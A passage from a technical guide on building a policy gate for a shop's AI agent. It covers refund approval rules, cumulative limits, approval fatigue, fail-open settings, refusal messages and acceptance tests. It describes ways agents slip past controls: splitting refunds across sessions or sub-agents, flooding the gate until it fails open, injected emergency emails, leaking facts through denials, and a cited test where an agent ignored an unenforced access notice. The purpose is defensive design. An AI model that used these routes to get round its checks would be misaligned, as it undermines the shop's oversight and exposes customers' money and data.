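The rule above lets the agent use the same approval twice, because `formerly` tests only whether an approval exists. If the agent refunds 620 euros at 10:10 and again at 10:20, the condition is true both times, and the shop pays out 1,240 euros on one approval.

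For single use, AWS offers the operator `since`. The shop replaces the temporal condition with:

```text
when temporal {
  !AgentCore::Action::"Payments___issue_refund"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    input.order: context.input.order,
    input.amount_eur: context.input.amount_eur
  }
  since within 1h
  AgentCore::Action::"Approvals___request_approval"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
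    input.order: context.input.order,
    input.amount_eur: context.input.amount_eur,
    output.approved: true
  }
}
```

It now requires an approval within the past hour and no completed refund of the same amount for the same order since that approval. The refund at 10:10 passes and uses up the approval, so the refund at 10:20 needs a new approval.

Both halves have to specify the order and the amount. If the first half left them out, a 20-euro refund for someone else's order would use up the supervisor's approval. An approval for 620 euros would also cover a refund of 2,000 euros if the second half left them out. AWS's rule for large trades has both faults.

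If the agent sends the same refund request twice within a second, both calls still pass, because the first hasn't completed when the engine evaluates the other. Matching `request` in the first half doesn't help, because the current request counts as an event and would block itself. Instead, the shop can add a forbid rule that counts refund requests for the same order in the past hour and applies when there is more than one. AWS handles only one authorization request per session at a time, so the count for the second call should include the first.

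This extra rule also blocks retries for an hour after a failed payment. I would be cautious about dropping it, because a payment can go through even when its confirmation is lost.

 

The shop may want two approvers for some actions. AWS's `count` operator isn't enough, because it counts events, not people, so one supervisor could satisfy it by approving twice. The approval tool should collect both answers itself and return "approved" only when two different people have agreed.

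### Ten refunds of 450 euros

Ten refunds of 450 euros each pass the 500-euro rule, and together they cost 4,500 euros. A cumulative limit adds the new amount to the earlier ones:

allow only if (sum of refunds in the past 24 hours) + (this refund) ≤ 3,000 euros

In Dogwood:

```text
forbid(
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Payments___issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<the shop's gateway>"
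)
when temporal {
  exists (spent: Long).
    (sum eur for (eur: Long), (k: Timepoint). where
      (formerly within 24h
        (AgentCore::Action::"Payments___issue_refund"::request{
          eventResource: resource,
          input.amount_eur: eur } && tp(k))))
    == spent && spent > 3000
};
```

The sum includes the current request. Six refunds of 450 euros total 2,700 euros and pass, but the seventh fails because it would bring the total to 3,150. The variable `k` marks the time of each event, presumably so that two refunds of 450 euros count separately. The 24-hour window is rolling, so a refund from Monday at 16:00 still counts on Tuesday at 15:00. According to InfoQ, AWS plans to add windows tied to the calendar.

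If the limit added up `response` events, parallel calls could exceed it. InfoQ cites an AWS example in which three $2,000 transfers arrive together under a $5,000 cap. None has completed when the rule checks them, so the responses add up to zero and all three pass. If the rule adds up requests instead, the total reaches $6,000 at the third transfer, and the rule denies that transfer.

### Restrictions belong in forbid rules

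AWS's private-bank walkthrough is a useful warning, because several of its published rules don't do what the text promises:

| Stated control | What the published rule does |
|---|---|
| Trade only in a portfolio that the client lookup returned | Compares the profile IDs in two requests and never tests the lookup's result |
| No more than $60,000 of trades per session | Adds up a cost field from price lookups, not trades |
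| No trades after 15 minutes without the adviser | Permits trades only if the adviser has been absent for 15 minutes |

The last mistake is writing `unless` where the rule needs `when`. Correcting each rule wouldn't be enough, because the walkthrough has them as separate permit rules for the same trading tool. A $50,000 trade without approval would still pass if the agent had looked up a price in the past 30 seconds. The bank's restrictions belong in forbid rules, like the shop's freeze.

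### Work split across sessions and sub-agents

The 3,000-euro limit applies to one session. If the agent starts a new session for each 450-euro refund, no session reaches the limit. AWS states that its session limits can't stop a determined caller, because the caller supplies the session ID.

The shop's rules also conflict with each other. The email rule works best with a separate session for each complaint, and AWS recommends narrow sessions because a session handles only one authorization request at a time. But a daily limit needs a session that lasts all day. Even then, the agent would have separate totals for Lena and each of her colleagues, because the user's identity is part of the session.

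The daily limit therefore belongs in the payment server, which can keep one total for the whole shop. The server has to check the total and add the new amount in one indivisible step, or parallel refunds can again each pass the check and together exceed the limit. Starting a new session doesn't reset this total, and neither does handing part of the work to a second agent (a sub-agent).

Sub-agents can also get around the email rule if one reads the orders and passes the text to another, which sends it from a session with no record of the reading. AWS can follow such a chain automatically if it consists only of AgentCore's own gateways and hosted agents in one account and region. A component that the shop runs itself, such as a server cluster, has to forward the token that links the calls.

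### The cost of keeping a history

A gate that checks earlier actions has to store events, and InfoQ reports that these checks can take longer as the log grows. The log must have trustworthy timestamps and authenticated events, and the shop must decide how long to keep it because it contains customers' data. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* also treats reliable information about where data came from as a prerequisite for rules about earlier actions.

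Cedar's formal analysis tools don't support temporal conditions, so the shop has to test sequences of calls instead. AWS limits each policy engine to 25 temporal policies and each policy to three temporal operators. The open-source interpreter that came with Dogwood is for experiments, not production. AWS has since announced a separate Dogwood Local Engine.

Adding or updating a temporal policy can also erase the history, because AWS then ends all active sessions that depend on such policies. If an engineer does this at 10:30, the supervisor's approval from 10:05 is lost, which is only inconvenient. But any running total in those sessions also returns to zero, so the shop should make such changes after the refund window closes.

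### Approvers who stop reading

An approval rule can check that the supervisor clicked "approve", but not that she read the request. Most of the evidence on whether people read these requests comes from coding agents, which ask for permission far more often than the shop's agent would.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of those prompts are probably for safe commands, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. The software blog Hyrax describes a more informative test, in which testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automatic classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. These figures are Anthropic's own, and the company uses the comparison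 to justify making the automatic mode the default.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) offers evidence from a preregistered experiment. It assigned participants to approve actions by hand, to use an automatic mode or to write their own permission policy. Some of the agent's actions went beyond its task. The table shows how many of these overreaching actions participants approved when a prompt asked them:

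| Condition | Approved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by hand | 96 of 238 | 40.3% |
| Automatic mode | 142 of 308 | 46.1% |
| Own policy | 133 of 199 | 66.8% |

The last row isn't directly comparable, because people who wrote a policy were prompted only about actions their policy sent to them. But among the first 94 participants in the analysis, the policy group also blocked less overreach overall than the group that approved actions by hand, by 25 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.8 to 40.2). The policy group had only 16 people, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The result is a reason to have engineers, rather than each employee who uses the agent, write and test the shop's rules.

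Prompts can also fail because they contain too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval, sometimes to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

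Some coding tools prompt users less often by letting them approve a kind of action for a whole session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions against treating repeated approval as a sign of growing trust, since users may approve out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. In the shop, a session-long approval would also bring back the reuse problem, because one click would cover every later refund in the session.

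The shop does better if it rarely asks for approval. If its agent issues 200 refunds a day and only the four above 500 euros need approval, the supervisor reads four requests and the fixed limits cover the other 196. Each request should show the exact order and amount that the rule will compare, taken from the call rather than the agent's summary. It should also show what the customer paid, any earlier refunds for the order, and the day's refund total.

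How these facts are arranged may also matter. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tests this with 80 volunteers, who each made 12 approval decisions using one of four interfaces. Two of the interfaces show the same facts, but one lists earlier actions by time and the other links them to their combined effect. For the shop's seventh refund, the first would list six earlier refunds of 450 euros each, and the second would state that approving this one brings the day's total to 3,150 euros.

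## Switching the gate on, handling refusals and testing it

The shop now has rules for amounts, hours, risk, earlier actions and approvals. Enforcing them all at once would be risky because a single missing permission can stop the agent from starting, so a rollout begins with a trial in which the gate blocks nothing.

### A trial run before enforcement

Google's tutorial for Agent Gateway follows this order:

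1. Start the gateway in dry-run mode, in which it evaluates every request but lets everything through.
2. Register every destination that the agent uses.
3. Write the rules.
4. Send the agent some ordinary requests and read the log.
5. Turn on enforcement.

A companion tutorial from Google explains that an agent fails to start if it sends its traffic to an unfinished gateway, so the gateway has to be ready and permissive before the agent starts. Destinations have to be registered before rules are written for them, because Google Cloud rejects a rule for an unregistered destination at creation. Google Cloud's *Configure IAM agent policies* recommends applying rules through an automated deployment pipeline, which catches such errors before the rules go live.

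Dry-run mode gives no protection, so Google Cloud advises using it in a staging environment, a test copy of the live system. The shop's trial should last at least a week, because a shorter one could miss the Sunday database window.

A dry run also can't show how the agent reacts to a refusal. If the rules would have denied the fifth of a task's 40 calls, the log still contains the 35 calls that followed, although a blocked agent might have given up or tried something else. So the shop should finish its trial by enforcing the rules in staging.

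### Reading the log

One of several pitfalls in the tutorial's log involves the messages that open an MCP connection. The tutorial's rule admits them by accepting an empty tool name. Another type of rule, in Google Cloud's *Delegate authorization with Service Extensions*, needs the setting `MATCH_BASE_PROTOCOL_METHODS` to admit them. Without that setting, the agent can't open a session, and the fault may look like a broken server.

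The agent also contacts services that no user asked for. In the tutorial, these are its language model, a telemetry service that collects performance data, and a service that looks up the cloud project. Each needs its own rule before enforcement starts.

During the dry run, the gateway's log marks requests to those three services as "ALLOWED", although the tutorial doesn't add rules for them until later. The label evidently means that the gateway forwarded the request. A builder who searches this log for "DENIED" will find nothing and may wrongly conclude that the rules are complete. The `granted` field in Identity-Aware Proxy's separate audit log shows whether the rules permit a request. Google Cloud's *Govern your agents* recommends compiling a "would have been blocked" report from the logs before enforcement.

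Once the gateway enforces its rules, one refused call can leave two log lines. The first has the status code 403 and the result "DENIED". The second has no status code and the result "ALLOWED", because the gateway logs another event when it closes the connection. The shop should count an "ALLOWED" line as a permitted refund only if it has a status code. Otherwise, its weekly comparison with the payment provider's list would include refunds that never happened.

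A 403 can come from the gate or from the destination. According to Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot Agent Gateway connectivity*, the gateway's refusals contain the text "Egress request is not authorized", and different wording suggests that the destination refused the call. The guide also warns that in the older allow policies, a rule for one destination replaces the registry-wide rule instead of adding to it. If the shop permits all its agents at the registry level and then adds a rule for one agent on the payment server, the others lose access to that server.

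For its own gate, the shop should log the caller, the tool, the arguments, the time, the risk level and its age, the rule applied, and whether enforcement was on. A reference number in both the log and the refusal lets staff find the entry when someone complains. The agent must not be able to edit or delete the log.

### When the policy engine gives no answer

A gate fails open if it lets calls through when the policy engine doesn't answer, and fails closed if it refuses them. Google's tutorial changes this setting together with the mode:

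| Setting | Dry run | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| `iamEnforcementMode` | `DRY_RUN` | Left out |
| `failOpen` | `true` | `false` |
| `timeout` | 1 second | 1 second |

Google Cloud's *Set up Agent Gateway* confirms that leaving out the mode turns enforcement on. If a builder removes that line but forgets `failOpen`, the gate enforces its rules only when the engine answers within a second.

Google's current page on Service Extensions sets `failOpen` to false even for dry runs, but an earlier copy set it to true in the enforcement sample. Anyone who copied the older sample should check this setting. With the current dry-run sample, an outage of the engine would presumably still block calls. That helps expose the problem early in staging, but the tutorial's setting is safer for a trial on live traffic.

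Suppose the engine is unavailable for 0.1% of the shop's 50,000 daily calls:

50,000 × 0.001 = 50 calls a day

A gate that fails open lets these 50 calls through unchecked, while one that fails closed refuses them. If 2,000 of the day's calls are refunds, about two of the 50 will be too. Failing closed makes those two customers wait, while failing open lets both refunds through without the limits on amount, hours and risk.

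If 10 of the 50,000 calls were harmful and outages struck at random, failing open would let through one harmful call about every 100 days. But an attacker who controls an agent can cause an outage by making the agent flood the gate with calls until the engine stops answering in time. The agent can then send the call that the rules would deny.

Agents can cause such an overload without an attacker. CNOE's *Feature Specification* (2026), from an open-source community that builds tools for internal software platforms, describes a fault on new installations. The agent requested the tools of every MCP server at once, and each request triggered a permission check. The checks had to queue and took 75 to 150 milliseconds or more, while the gateway's default time limit was 200 milliseconds. If an engine handles one check at a time and each takes 90 milliseconds, the third finishes after 270 milliseconds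 and misses the limit. The gateway failed closed, refusing requests whose checks were late, and users saw messages saying that healthy servers were unavailable.

CNOE's *Phase 0 Research* (2026) reports that the maintainers rejected failing open outright. They raised the time limit to 10 seconds, which means a stuck engine can hold up each call for that long. They also planned up to three attempts for each server, with pauses of about a quarter and half a second. The developers had tested the longer limit on a local installation, but the retries were still a draft. The agent must retry only after a timeout, never after a genuine denial. Both can arrive as a 403, so if the agent's software can't tell them apart, it shouldn't retry.

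### Which calls may fail open

The proxy should fail closed for refunds, database changes and outgoing emails, because a refused call can be retried later, while deleting a table or leaking an address may be irreversible.

Reading orders is different, because the shop always lets the operations agent do it, whatever the hour or risk level. Refusing those reads during an outage therefore protects nothing, but failing open completely would also let other agents read orders. A better solution is a fixed fallback rule in the gate that lets only the operations agent read orders while the engine is down. The gate still has to authenticate the agent and record each read. Without those records, the history used by the email rule would be missing the reads, and the agent could email a stranger afterwards.

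Products may not offer this choice for each tool. The open-source gateway in CNOE's platform, agentgateway, sets the failure mode for each outside checker and lists the MCP methods that the checker covers. Reads and refunds both use the method `tools/call`, so the shop would have to put its reading tools on a separate MCP server with its own setting.

Failing closed also requires a plan for the work that stops. *Authorizing MCP tool calls at the gateway or inside the proxy*, a post by the authorization vendor Cerbos, cites guidance from the industry coalition CoSAI, *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026). Under that guidance, gateways for highly capable agents must fail closed and have a defined fallback, such as handing control to a person or halting the agent. In the shop, staff would issue refunds by hand, and database work would wait for the next Sunday.

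### Emergency access

Sometimes the gate blocks urgent work because the engine is down or a rule is wrong. In Google's product, the quickest remedy is to switch back to dry-run mode, which Google Cloud suggests as a temporary way to find blocked connections at startup. This is too broad for emergency access because it lifts the rules for every agent behind the gateway.

Emergency access should go to people instead of the agent. The shop can keep one emergency database account that works without the gate, the policy engine and, ideally, the usual login service. Opening it should take two people and set off an alarm, and afterwards someone should review what they did and change the password. The shop also needs to rehearse this, because an account that nobody has used for two years may no longer work.

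If the engine is running and only a rule is wrong, an engineer can restore the previous version of the rules or add a permission with an end time. If the wrong rule is a ban, the engineer has to edit the ban itself.

The agent should have no tool for requesting emergency access, because an email claiming an emergency, like the supposed CFO's demand in the prompt experiment, could persuade the agent to use it.

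### What a refusal should tell the agent

In Google's tutorial, the agent may search for data sets but not fetch their contents. A tester asks it to compare diabetes levels in Peru and Slovakia. The agent finds the data sets, tries to fetch the figures and is refused. It then repeats the call and leaves its answer incomplete. The retry was pointless because neither the rule nor the call had changed.

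*AC4A* (2026), an access-control design for agents, treats refusals as part of normal operation. The operator chooses how the agent responds to a refusal, such as by asking the user for permission or suggesting a way to do without it. In the riskiest mode, a language model writes the missing permission and the agent retries until the call passes. *AC4A* warns that hostile text could manipulate this model, so the shop should not use that mode.

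Explaining a refusal reduces pointless retries. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) put a gate in front of agents serving simulated retail, airline and telecom customers. In one condition, the gate told the agent only that its call had not run. In the other, it also named the broken rule and gave a hint, such as to ask the customer for confirmation.

| | Bare refusal | Reason and hint |
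|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Distinct actions refused | 620 | 526 |
| Refused actions later carried out correctly | 34 | 48 |
| Tasks completed | 68.9% | 70.9% |

One of the smaller models tried each refused action 1.9 times on average when it got a bare refusal and 1.4 times when it was told the reason. The gain in completed tasks could be due to chance (p = 0.13), but the rise in corrected actions probably isn't (p = 0.02). All five models are from the Qwen family and most are small, so a stronger agent might benefit more or less from an explanation.

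*KAIJU* (2026) argues against telling the model why a call was refused. Its gate reports only a generic failure, because a model that learns the reason can rephrase a command, try another tool or probe for the exact limit.

That danger is real only for some rules. An attacker who learns that a message scored 0.43 against a threshold of 0.4 can reword it until it passes, but knowing the shop's office hours doesn't help anyone get a refund at night. The shop should therefore explain its fixed rules and keep the details of its detectors private.

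A refusal can also reveal protected facts. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes an attacker who makes an agent request something forbidden, infers a fact from the denial and passes it on through a later, harmless-looking call. If the shop's gate returned "refused because this customer is under investigation for fraud", the agent could repeat that in an email to the customer. The gate would also reveal that an order exists if it returned different responses for missing orders and orders the agent may not read.

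| Cause of the refusal | What the agent learns | What only the log contains |
|---|---|---|
| Outside office hours | The hours and the next opening time | Name of the rule |
| Refund above 500 euros | It must request a supervisor's approval for the full amount | Name of the rule |
| Tool never permitted | Not available; don't retry | Name of the rule |
| High risk or suspicious text | Not permitted; a person will look at it | Risk level, score, threshold, matched text |
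| Engine gave no answer | Temporary fault; retry twice, then stop | Error and waiting time |

The table keeps the threshold secret, but if all other refusals are specific, an attacker can still guess that a vague one means something raised suspicion.

For a refund requested on Tuesday at 18:10, the gate could return:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "isError": true,
    "content": [{
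      "type": "text",
      "text": "Not executed. Refunds are open on weekdays, 09:00 to 17:00 Berlin time. Do not repeat this call before Wednesday 09:00. For urgent cases, contact customer service. Reference 7F3A."
    }]
  }
}
```

"Not executed" matters because the agent should respond differently to a refusal and a timeout. After a refusal, it can be sure that no money moved, but after a timeout at the payment service, the refund may have gone through. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) recommends checking whether the action has already taken effect before trying again. The shop's agent should therefore look up the order's refunds before retrying.

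A refusal message can't replace actually blocking the call. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) tested agents by asking them to check the free disk space on a server that displayed a notice denying them access but didn't enforce it. At first, every agent stopped at the notice. When the prompt claimed that the agent was authorized, the most capable model went ahead, although agents running in Claude Code still stopped.

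### How small error rates add up

A gate that wrongly refuses 1% of legitimate calls sounds accurate, but an agent may need 40 calls to finish a task. If the errors are independent, the chance that a task meets at least one is:

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%

At 50,000 calls a day, the shop's agents carry out 1,250 such tasks, and about 414 of them include at least one wrong refusal. To keep affected tasks below 5%, the shop would need an error rate of about 0.13% per call.

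However, errors are rarely independent. A wrong rule for one tool refuses every call to it but doesn't affect tasks that don't use it, so fewer than a third of tasks may be affected, but retrying won't help those that are. An engine outage affects all the tasks running at the time and no others. The shop should therefore count affected tasks directly, as well as refused calls.

When the gate wrongly refuses a call, the task doesn't have to fail if the agent reports what it finished and passes the rest to a person. The agent in the tutorial instead leaves the answer incomplete without explanation, which turns a small error into a failed task.

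### Acceptance tests

Before the shop relies on its gate, it should write down the expected result of each test and then run the test. All refunds below are for 450 euros, and the risk is low unless the test changes it.

| Test | What the tester does | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds open | Requests a refund on Tuesday at 08:59:59 and 09:00:01 in Berlin | Deny, then allow |
| Refunds close | Requests a refund on Tuesday at 16:59:59 and 17:00:01 in Berlin | Allow, then deny |
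| Database window opens | Adds a column on Sunday at 01:59:59 and 02:00:01 UTC | Deny, then allow |
| Last safe start | Adds a column on Sunday at 03:29:59 and 03:30:01 UTC | Allow, then deny |
| Clock change | Requests a refund at 07:30 UTC on Friday 23 and Monday 26 October 2026 | Allow, then deny |
| Risk change in mid-task | Reads an order, sets the risk to high, requests a refund, reads again | Allow, deny, allow |
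| Missing signal | Requests a refund with no risk level, then with one that is an hour old | Deny both |
| Stopped policy engine | Reads an order and requests a refund | Allow under the fallback rule, deny |
| Slow policy engine | Repeats the previous test with answers that take two seconds | Same results |
| Direct route | Connects to the database from the agent's machine with a valid password | No connection |

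In the clock test, 07:30 UTC is 09:30 in Berlin on the Friday and 08:30 on the Monday, after the clocks have gone back. A rule with a fixed UTC window fails on one of the two days.

The shop can test the boundaries without waiting for Sunday night by running a copy of the policy engine and passing it the relevant times. It should still test the real gateway a minute before and a minute after each boundary, because the copy can't reveal whether the gateway's clock is wrong.

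The shop should test a slow engine as carefully as a stopped one, since CNOE's fault came from slow answers. It should also start all its agents at once and check that none loses access to a permitted tool. If the gate refuses a call because of a rule, the tester should repeat the call several times to make sure that no retry succeeds.

A gate also fails a test when it is stricter than intended. *AgentWall* (2026), a gate for agents on a user's own computer, had one such result in its published tests. It should have asked the user before letting the agent delete a folder, but it denied the command.

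The tester should check that the payment provider has no record of any refund the gate denied. The shop should repeat all the tests after any change to the rules, the tools or the gateway's software.

### What to measure

Staff and customers complain about wrong refusals, but usually nobody complains when the gate wrongly allows a call, so the shop has to measure those errors by planting test calls that the rules should deny. If the gate denies all 300 planted calls, the true rate of wrongly allowed calls of that kind is probably below 1%. To measure wrong refusals, someone reviews a sample of refusals each week. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends counting a refusal as an error only if faulty rules or faulty evaluation caused it.

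A second experiment by Sankar and colleagues shows why the two rates should be considered together. In simulated attacks, their gate cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. It also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 53.1% to 12.5%, because the test policy permitted no writes. In the telecom tasks, which rarely need writes, attack success fell from 55.1% to 2.4% without reducing the share of ordinary tasks completed.

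The *Five-Plane* proposal suggests reporting the delay the gate adds as a share of the time the whole action takes, including the model's response. A delay of 100 milliseconds doubles the time of a quick lookup but hardly matters when the model takes five seconds to write the call.

Independent measurements of gateways in daily use are scarce. CNOE's developers reported the figures for their own platform, which people install and use. The other figures below come from researchers who timed their own prototypes. *aiAuthZ* (2026) and *AgentWall* evaluate written rules locally. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) also uses written rules, and *Governed MCP* (2026) adds a check by a language model.

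| Who measured | Delay per call | Over 40 calls in a row |
|---|---|---|
| *aiAuthZ* | 0.006 to 0.030 ms | About 1 ms at most |
| *AgentWall* | 0.198 ms on average | 8 ms |
| *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* | 39.8 ms | 1.6 seconds |
| CNOE, under load | 75 to 150 ms or more | 3 to 6 seconds or more |
| *Governed MCP* | About 358 ms | 14 seconds |

The *aiAuthZ* figure is surprisingly low for a check that includes two encrypted database writes, which suggests that the gate didn't wait for a disk. The two local gates evaluate their rules in well under a millisecond on average, but written rules aren't always that fast. Validating a policy took almost 40 milliseconds in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*. Of the two slowest systems, CNOE contacts a separate authorization service and *Governed MCP* runs a model. *Governed MCP* can handle about 2.8 calls a second. The shop's 50,000 calls would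 average 1.7 a second if they all fell within eight office hours, so a busy quarter of an hour could create a queue.

The time to revoke is the time between the decision to cut off an agent and the first call that fails. *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) reports a median of 127 milliseconds and a 99th percentile of 192 milliseconds for a prototype that monitors agents' actions and reacts to violations. This measurement starts when an action ends, so the first harmful refund would already have gone out, but at 20 calls a minute such a system would usually stop the second.

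The shop can measure how long its own bans take to work by running a test agent that calls a harmless tool once a second. An engineer bans the agent and counts the calls that still succeed. The shop should repeat the test for each service that accepts tokens without going through the gate, where thousands of calls could succeed before the token expires.
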